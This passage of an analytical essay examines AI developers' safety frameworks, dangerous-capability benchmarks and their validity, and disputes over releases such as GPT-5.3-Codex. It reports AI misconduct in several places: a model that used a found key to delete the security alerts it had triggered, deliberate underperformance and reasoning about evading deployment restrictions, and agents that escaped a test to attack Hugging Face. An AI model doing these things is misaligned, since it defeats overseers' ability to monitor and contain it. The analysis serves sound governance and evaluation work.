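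Outsiders could see that Anthropic had moved up a level, but it was harder for them to judge whether the stronger safeguards were sufficient. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's policy set out its level-two protections in detail but described level three mostly through broad aims such as "defense in depth". Outsiders therefore had no precise standard to check the new safeguards against.

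OpenAI's best-documented case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 and the first that it treated as High for cyberattack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, each for a skill that attackers had needed in past incidents of severe harm:

- **Finding and exploiting flaws.** The model attempts professional-level problems from hacking competitions.
- **Working consistently.** In CVE-Bench, it has to exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications.
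- **Completing an attack.** In the Cyber Range, it has to work through a simulated network from beginning to end.

A model has to pass three tests (competition problems, CVE-Bench and simulated attacks) before OpenAI considers it potentially High. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex matched it on the competition problems and did slightly better on CVE-Bench, at 90% against 87%. The larger gain was on the simulated attacks, where it completed 12 of the 15 at least once in 16 attempts, up from eight for its predecessor.

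OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and tracked risky behaviour by account. People who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence. The company had some evidence for doing less, since the model solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges in a separate test run by Irregular. However, the restrictions were fairly light, because any logged-in user could use the model's cyber abilities by default.

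OpenAI's High classification for biology had become more routine by then. GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median expert on correcting laboratory protocols but above the median specialist on virology questions. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model cannot appear harmless by declining to answer. The company was already treating other GPT-5 models as High in biology and kept the same safeguards, so it did not have to settle what the mixed results meant.

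Tests that did not visibly change a release, such as those Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 3 Pro and Meta ran on Muse Spark, are harder to learn from. Both companies adopted the procedure, but that does not show what they would do if the result were alarming.

A developer may release a model despite an alarming evaluation result. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical for cyberattack, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such a release can be consistent with a safety framework if the safeguards are strong enough. But OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguard reports, partly because the details could help attackers, so outsiders largely have to trust its judgement that the safeguards are sufficient.

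Some changes to releases are not the developer's decision. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026. That order doesn't show whether Anthropic follows its own policy. Z.ai, however, chose to delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of a dangerous capability, even though it had not published a framework. Some companies that have frameworks have yet to show that an evaluation result changed anything.

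### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by taking fewer precautions than its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework called for further safeguards once a model reached High for cyberattack. These were meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

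OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. OpenAI's tests had not shown long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But the company said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests.

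Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. He is general counsel at Encode, an advocacy group whose founder sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

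The system card gives the critics some support. In it, OpenAI wrote that the model's progress through simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". In one test, the model found a key in a log, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and then completed the task. But improved autonomy may still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind, and simulated attacks test autonomy only narrowly.

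Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely deceived people, but was much better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to. The model also sometimes underperformed on purpose, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo warned that the gains in ability might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI made about autonomy.

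OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in its two decisions. It applied the safeguards for cyberattack because it could not rule out a dangerous level of ability. It had no definitive test for autonomy, but left the safeguards out on the basis of substitute tests. OpenAI may have read its framework correctly, but it was less cautious about autonomy even though it was less able to measure that danger.

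The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

### Missing risk tiers and a lawsuit

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not publish the risk tiers it had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

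OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and described the newer document as explaining how its existing practices fit the regulations. It may have done the assessments privately, so the missing tiers do not prove that it skipped them. But the public cannot check whether it kept this promise, and loss of control was the danger that had caused OpenAI the most trouble that summer.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California sued the company in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs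 of the escape in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

OpenAI objects that California has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A company spokesperson said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

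The case concerns testing, a stage that release decisions do not cover. Testing a model without its safeguards is a good way to elicit its capabilities, but it leaves containment and monitoring as the main protection. A company can therefore cause harm by running a testing method that it has adopted faithfully.

OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the two figures count the same kind of incident, at most about a third were public. This gap is a serious problem for any index that depends on published documents.

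The allegations in a complaint are unproven, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that no system card would include. California says OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state brought the case under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, so a ruling may not settle what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

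### Are the frameworks for show?

In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt plans, departments and procedures because the people they depend on expect a proper organisation to have them. These formal structures bring legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they improve the work. Because following them strictly can make the work less efficient, organisations tend to keep them separate from their daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They do this by leaving their goals vague, avoiding close inspection and relying on everyone's good faith.

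Some of the evidence fits this theory well. Most of the twelve frameworks use vague language about major steps such as pausing development, and none protects outside evaluators' findings from interference. OpenAI's two frameworks fit it even better, because the company wrote one to meet legal requirements but followed the other in the assessments it published for its next models.

The theory does not explain the safeguards on Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, whose developers changed how they released the models after testing them. It also does not explain why so many frameworks lack a risk committee or a chief risk officer, which would be an easy way to impress regulators. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and most scored zero for a committee. These companies may have been avoiding anyone with the authority to say no, or their risk management may still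 be at an early stage.

Companies may also fail to act because nobody knows how. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, and the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned this area, so OpenAI's choice could reflect weak methods as much as a wish to avoid being constrained by its framework.

That excuse is less convincing for the risk tiers missing in September. OpenAI had already assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra for cyberattack under the Preparedness Framework, and could have published a tier for that risk by adding one line to each system card. Its tiers for loss of control were still mostly exploratory, so it may not have known how to assign them.

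## Does a borrowed method still measure the same thing?

A developer can act faithfully on a test result and still make a bad decision if the score does not measure the danger. Borrowing a test makes this more likely, because the new user may run it under different conditions, use the score for a different purpose, or describe the result in words that other people understand differently.

Researchers who study measurement call the attribute a score should stand for a "construct". *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which audits the safety benchmark HarmBench, explains that a score loses its construct validity when it stops tracking that attribute. For a hacking benchmark, the construct might be the ability to break into a company's network, while the score is only the share of puzzles the model solved. Someone has to show that models that solve more puzzles are also better at breaking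 into networks.

Repeating a borrowed test is not enough to show that it still measures the same thing, because a test can give the same misleading result every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists better checks: whether the tasks cover the relevant field, whether scores agree with those on related tests and differ from those on unrelated ones, and whether scores predict behaviour after release.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticizes safety test scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because test designers first turn an abstract danger into prompts or scenarios, then reduce the model's answers to a number. Of the safety benchmarks it surveyed, 68% used isolated exchanges of one message and one answer, whereas a real cyberattack can take dozens of steps.

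### Attempts, missing tasks and safeguards

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 evidence shows how much test conditions differ between developers, even when they use the same or similar benchmarks.

| Developer | Test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cybench | 35 of the 40 problems |
| Meta | Cybench | Pass@1 to pass@30, with up to 100 submitted flags per problem |
| OpenAI | Its own set of hacking-competition problems | Pass@12, from 16 runs of each problem |
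| OpenAI | CVE-Bench | 34 of the 40 problems, pass@1 from three runs, no source code |
| xAI | Virology Capabilities Test | Only the questions without images |
| Google DeepMind | RE-Bench | Five of the seven tasks |

The number of attempts can affect a score more than anything else in the table. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, its expected pass@1 is 20%, but its expected pass@12 is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%.

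In practice, one failed attempt at a problem makes another more likely, because the model has the same gaps in its knowledge every time and often starts with the same idea. If it always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, pass@1 and pass@12 are both 20%. If it has a 40% chance on half the problems and no chance on the others, pass@1 is still 20% but pass@12 is about 50%. A pass@1 of 20% therefore does not determine pass@12, which could be anywhere between 20% and 93%.

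Attempts are also easy to confuse with trials. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's Cybench result for Claude Opus 4.7 as pass@10 in one place and as pass@1 with ten trials in another. Pass@1 with ten trials averages the results, which makes the score more precise without raising it. Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds. In the independent example above, the same ten runs would give an expected score of 20% under pass@1 and 89% under pass@10.

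Whether pass@12, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts, is a useful measure depends on the attacker. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can try twelve times and see at once which attempt worked, so pass@12 is a fair measure of the danger. An intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm may get only one attempt. In biology, a novice with twelve different answers may have no way to tell which is correct. A company that applied pass@12 from its cyber tests to laboratory advice would be assuming that the attacker can recognise the right answer.

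Leaving out tasks can be harmless. *Cybench*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, attributes the omission of five of the test's 40 problems to infrastructure constraints. Claude Mythos Preview solved the other 35 every time. Even if it had failed all five missing problems, it would have scored 87.5%, so the omission hardly affects the conclusion that the test had become too easy.

Google DeepMind ran only five of the seven RE-Bench tasks, and including the other two could have changed the average considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on the five it attempted, where 1 is the score of a human-written solution. If it had scored zero on the other two, its average would have been about 0.91. Very high scores on them would have raised the average. Google DeepMind can still compare its own models on the five tasks, but it cannot treat the result as a score on the whole benchmark.

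xAI's omission changes the skill under test. Virologists learn partly by looking at cell cultures and gels, which is why the test includes photographs. The human average of about 22% also comes from the complete test, so it is a poor comparison for a model that answered only the text questions.

Safeguards can change which model a tester is measuring. When outsiders tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters refused some prompts and sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. A tester who did not notice the switch could have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. Anthropic runs its own cyber tests on the Mythos version of the model with safeguards off, and it warns that some of the results may not be comparable with public leaderboards. Scores with safeguards on are evidence of what an ordinary customer could do, while scores with safeguards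 off are evidence of what a trusted customer or someone who stole the weights could do.

### CyberGym as a warning and as an advertisement

Anthropic used CyberGym to assess the cyber risk from Opus 4.7, whereas Z.ai reported GLM-5's score only as a measure of performance. This is not simply a difference between American and Chinese companies, because Anthropic also included CyberGym in its launch graph for Fable 5, as the software-security firm Endor Labs noted, and Z.ai later used the benchmark in both ways. In its model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai calls the model "state of the art" on CyberGym and also says its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

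A test's purpose affects how developers train their models. A company that advertises its score has a reason to train on similar tasks, and the model may then improve more on the benchmark than on real attacks. If the company instead treats a high score as a sign of danger, it has a reason to train the model to score lower. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. If an attacker with the weights could easily restore those abilities, a low score would understate the danger. In either case, training with the test's subject in mind makes the score less trustworthy.

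*CyberGym* (2025) checked for one such problem, leaked answers, using 139 more recent vulnerabilities. It found no strong sign that leaks had affected the results, but the check does not cover models trained since then.

Descriptions of the test have also changed. Z.ai's card presents the GLM-5.3 result as evidence of "vulnerability discovery". But noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company blog post, points out that the task is to trigger a known bug, not to find a new one. Anthropic calls the same skill "vulnerability reproduction". Finding a new bug is harder for an attacker than triggering one that has already been described.

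Even within CyberGym, scores depend heavily on how much information the model gets, which varies across four levels. With the same agent software, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 3.45% of the tasks at the level with the least information and 17.12%, about five times as many, at the level with the most. A score reported without its level could therefore be misleading.

Small gaps between rivals mean very little under these conditions. Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 by 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 tasks out of 1,507. That is smaller than the standard error of a score in this range, which is about 0.9 points from chance alone.

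The software used to run a test can affect the score. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 with its own software, apparently on a subset of the tasks. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the same model scored 83.5% with OpenAI's Codex agent, some added instructions for submitting answers, and open internet access. The researchers denied their own agent internet access because it might look up the published vulnerability. Most benchmarks also lack uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an audit by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% had either.

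By September 2026 Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from its system card because its models were scoring close to the maximum. GLM-5.3 had reached the same range, and only harder tests such as ExploitBench still separated it from the American models. Epoch AI, a research group, had already found that nearly saturated benchmarks helped to hide how much better the released version of Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The gap was also harder to see because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. A developer with weaker models could still reasonably use CyberGym, because a test that is too easy for the best models can still measure weaker ones well.

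### Safety scores that track general ability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues popularised the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that the team found strong correlations between models' safety scores and their general capability on many safety benchmarks. A company could adopt one of these benchmarks, train a larger model and announce that safety had improved, without having done any safety work.

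The correlation is expected in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which should usually give higher scores to more capable models because they could do more harm without safeguards. It is more worrying in a test of behaviour, such as honesty, because a model that knows more facts will make fewer false statements even if it is just as willing to lie. MASK was designed to avoid confusing knowledge with honesty.

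*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks, using Spearman's correlation to check whether those with the same label ranked models in the same order. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Benchmarks of the same general capability mostly agreed, but for refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, correlations were often near or below zero. A model could therefore do well on one refusal test and poorly on another.

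A company therefore cannot replace a rival's refusal test with a different one and assume that it is still measuring the same thing. The safety benchmarks may still be well made, since refusing to help a criminal and refusing to insult a user may be separate skills, and the researchers warn that many safety concepts have several dimensions.

### What counts as a dangerous hacker

The wording of safety frameworks has the same problem. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and tried to express them in a common unit. The table adds the tiers from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that the company wrote to meet legal requirements.

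| Company and level | What crosses the cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Attacking many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helping attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
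| Anthropic, scaling policy | No cyber threshold since February 2026 |
| Anthropic, compliance framework, Tier 1 | Meaningful help with known methods, though people must still direct large operations |
| Anthropic, compliance framework, Tier 2 | Complete, autonomous operations with new methods that adapt to stay in place |

OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's concerns the harm that would follow. A model that automates attacks well enough to reach OpenAI's High level could still fall below Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if criminals already had equally effective tools.

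Anterola and colleagues conclude that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but this is true only of its scaling policy. In January, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) had already noted the separate compliance tiers in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders despite having no cyber threshold in its scaling policy.

Other companies' definitions differ in how skilled the attacker is. Jackson and colleagues found that Amazon's threshold concerns help for a moderately skilled attacker, while Microsoft's High level includes low-skilled ones. Magic has one of the few numerical definitions, which a model meets if it cuts an expert's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold.

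These differences became important in September 2026. On the 1st, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 in its lower tier because it had "yet to see novel offensive capability". Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". That may be consistent with OpenAI's rating, depending on how much protection makes a target "hardened". Because the companies compared their models with different descriptions, the two labels don't show which model is more dangerous, but running both models through the same attacks under the same conditions might.

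### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues propose to compare thresholds by expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then multiply this difference by a number that depends on how the model is released. The number is 1 for public access, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights.

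Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year with a 1% chance of success, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI increases the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, expected harm rises to $180 million, so AI has added $80 million. If restricting the model to vetted users cut exposure to a tenth, the added harm would fall to $8 million.

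Using their own estimates, Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. They compare this with the $1 billion damage threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. The comparison is loose because California's threshold applies to a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total.

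The inputs are also very uncertain. The calculation assumes that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers guessed the effects of different release methods and counted no benefit from defenders using AI. They trust only the broad conclusion about public access. Even at the low end of the range, the added harm would be nearly $14 billion.

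Their proposed minimum threshold does not depend on these figures. It applies when a model completes The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, at least some of the time with a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. Fixing the budget is sensible because models got up to 59% further with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and their progress showed no sign of levelling off.

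The rule for handling luck is weaker. Anterola and colleagues want to count the threshold as crossed only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the method they chose, a single success is always enough. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty.

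They also show how a copied number can become misleading. They recommend CyberGym for a higher threshold because the best score was only about 20%, a figure from the benchmark's 2025 paper. GLM-5 had scored 43.2% before their paper appeared in July 2026.

### Why biology has no common threshold yet

The three companies describe biological weapons risk more similarly than they measure it. Each company's lower threshold concerns significant help to people with limited expertise or resources. But Anterola and colleagues could not turn this shared idea into a threshold usable today.

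The main obstacle is that sophisticated biological attacks are very rare. Researchers can use breach reports and insurance claims to correct a bad estimate about cybercrime. For biological attacks, experts have to estimate how well a hypothetical attacker would do at each stage, and nobody can check those estimates against real attacks.

An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the chances of success multiply. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 0.2% chance of completing all the physical work. The overall chance is 0.1%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise it only to 0.2%, because the physical work would still be very difficult. Many existing tests measure knowledge and planning, where models have improved most. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, is still hard enough for the best models, and has support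 from several companies.

Anthropic's uplift trials come closest. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below the company's warning level of 2. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be noise. They are also not standardised, so other companies can't repeat them.

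The literal wording of a threshold can differ from what the company meant by it. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.7 system card that many models already gave "significant help" towards novel weapons, on a literal reading of its upper threshold. Anthropic did not read the threshold literally and judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed it. By September, the company was describing the threshold as the ability to replace rare expert talent, which is closer to what it had meant. A rival that had copied the older wording without Anthropic's interpretation could have reached the opposite decision.

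The researchers had more success with automated AI research. They proposed a shared threshold, which is met when progress is at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Translation adds another difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (protection from accidents and harm) and security (protection from attackers). Chinese speakers usually rely on context or a longer phrase, such as *shipin anquan* (food safety) or *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity), but English translators have to choose. The English titles of the standards committee TC260's "AI Safety Governance Framework" and "Basic Security Requirements" for generative AI therefore use different words, though both Chinese titles use *anquan*. The ChinAI newsletter avoided the choice by writing "Safety/Security" in the title of a translated report.

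The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and either translation can mislead. An English reader who sees that a Chinese model passed a "safety" assessment may assume that someone tested whether it would help with weapons, when the test mostly concerned forbidden content. A reader who sees "security" may think only of data theft and miss a section on loss of control. When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, it signalled a change of emphasis that a Chinese translation using *anquan* would lose.

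A standard's required tests are a more reliable guide to what it measures than its title or even its list of dangers. The Future of Life Institute describes a draft Shanghai standard that names biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among possible high-risk capabilities, much as Western frameworks do. But its testing clause on misuse covers only cyber risks such as malicious code, phishing and password cracking. A company could follow that clause exactly without finding out whether its model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

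### When is a changed test a better one?

Changing a test is often right. When OpenAI rewrote LAB-Bench's protocol questions to require short answers, it made lucky guesses much less likely, and its new human scores provided a suitable comparison. The simulated tampering that Tse and colleagues recommend for open-weight models is also a useful change, because a test copied exactly from closed models would miss what an attacker could do with the weights.

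A change counts as an improvement if the tester can say which danger the new version measures better and has evidence for it. OpenAI's short answers meet the first condition, and the new human baseline helps with the second. xAI would need to show that the text questions alone predict practical laboratory skill at least as well as the complete test. Google DeepMind left out tasks that need the internet, which may make testing safer but doesn't show that the test measures research ability more accurately.

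The tester should also run the old and new versions of the test on some of the same models. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score comes from a safer model or a harder test. Anthropic kept the Mythos Preview cyber tests for Opus 4.7 partly for this reason. Its later switch from CyberGym to ExploitGym is well justified because ExploitGym requires a working attack, not just a crash. ExploitGym also includes a check that the agent used the intended flaw.

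Anthropic used each model as the judge of its own attacks, so part of the difference between two models' scores could come from one being a stricter judge. Using the same judge for every model would rule this out.

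## Does convergence remove blind spots or make them common?

Using one AI judge for every model makes scores easier to compare, but any mistake the judge makes then affects every company's results. Shared questions, procedures and outside evaluators involve the same trade-off.

### What similar tests make possible

When rivals run the same test in the same way, a difference in their scores probably reflects a difference between their models, and other people can repeat the work. The ten members of the international testing network agreed to aim for this. UK AISI reports that they considered report templates an effective way to support it but could not agree on how flexible the templates should be. A common format also makes omissions easier to see. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google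 DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, to find which details of method each company had left out.

People find faults in a popular test sooner because more of them have a reason to examine it. When scores on CyberGym's Level 1 had bunched near the top, the security company depthfirst argued in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that some of the remaining failures did not reflect weaknesses in the models. Such faults could go unnoticed for years in a test that only one company uses.

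Developers with weak risk assessment have the most to gain from adopting other developers' tests. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in July 2026, while xAI got a D- and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F. For a company that publishes almost no tests of dangerous abilities, a borrowed test with known flaws is much better than nothing.

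### The chance that two tests miss the same danger

The case against similar tests rests on probability. Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability and that each of two tests has a chance m of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that both tests miss it is m². The correlation between the misses, ρ, shows how far they go together:

ρ = (chance that both miss − m²) / (m(1 − m))

The top line is the excess of joint misses over what independence would produce. The bottom line is the largest possible excess, which occurs when the tests always miss together, because the chance of a joint miss is then m, and m − m² = m(1 − m). Rearranging gives:

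chance that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

The table uses a miss rate of 20%. Its last column assumes a 10% chance of the danger before testing and no false alarms.

| Correlation, ρ | Chance that both tests miss the danger | Chance that the danger is there after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.2% |

At a correlation of 1, the second test adds nothing. At 0.5, it adds only as much as an independent test that misses 60% of dangers, since 0.2 × 0.6 is also 12%. A less accurate test that works differently can therefore add as much as a more accurate one that resembles the first.

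The effect grows with the number of companies. Five companies' models might all have the same dangerous ability, with each company's test having a 20% chance of missing it. If the tests were independent, the chance that all five would miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the tests were identical and always missed the same things, the chance would be 20%.

### Programs written separately still failed together

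The values of ρ in the table are only illustrative, but software engineers have measured how often separately written programs fail together. Some hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on the answer. In their calculations, they assumed that the versions would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the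 27 finished programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

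Contact between the students can't easily explain this, because the shared faults Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and the researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had concluded only that separate versions might be less reliable together than if they failed independently, not that separate versions were useless.

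Private AI tests may likewise have more in common than their makers realise. Two companies that have never seen each other's questions can still have the same blind spot because the danger they both overlook is hard to imagine or measure.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same decision system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation but still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because its errors are correlated across organisations.

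Using different AI models does not fully avoid shared blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would produce 33%. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, using a measure that accounts for how confident a model is in each option.

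Kim and colleagues also simulated as many as 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, all 20 would reject only 0.75²⁰ of them, or 0.3%. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of them may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant whom every model undervalues would get no interview, just as a danger that every test misses would go undetected.

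Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that such figures depend heavily on the comparison used. Two models may fail together just because a question is hard. When the researchers allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, which makes monoculture hardest to measure when the models are most alike. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the similarity seemed to vanish, because a question that all the models got wrong looked like a hard question. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

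When every test misses a danger, the remedy depends on whether the tests share a flaw or the danger is hard to detect. Replacing a test with a rival's can remove a flaw, but a danger that is hard for everyone to detect requires a better kind of test.

### Tests that stopped working at several companies at once

Capture-the-flag tests, the hacking puzzles on which Cybench is based, became too easy for several developers' models at about the same time. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations with Cybench in February 2025. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the problems within 30 attempts, and its system card called the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression", according to AI World. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on the company's own professional-level puzzles (Doroshenko, *AI Benchmark Digest*, 2026). Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing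 tests* (2026) reports that Armadin, a red-teaming company, had concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "useless".

OpenAI and Anthropic used different questions, so a leak or an error in one set cannot explain both results. But both companies' tests consisted of separate puzzles with no defender fighting back, and models became good at that kind of task. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders. Longer simulations may also become too easy. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a version of Claude Mythos has already completed all the British institute's simulated attacks.

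Developers can at least see this kind of failure, whereas a falsely low score gives no sign that it is wrong. When a score is near 100%, a company can tell that the test can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, but it then has to base its decisions on other evidence, which may be weaker.

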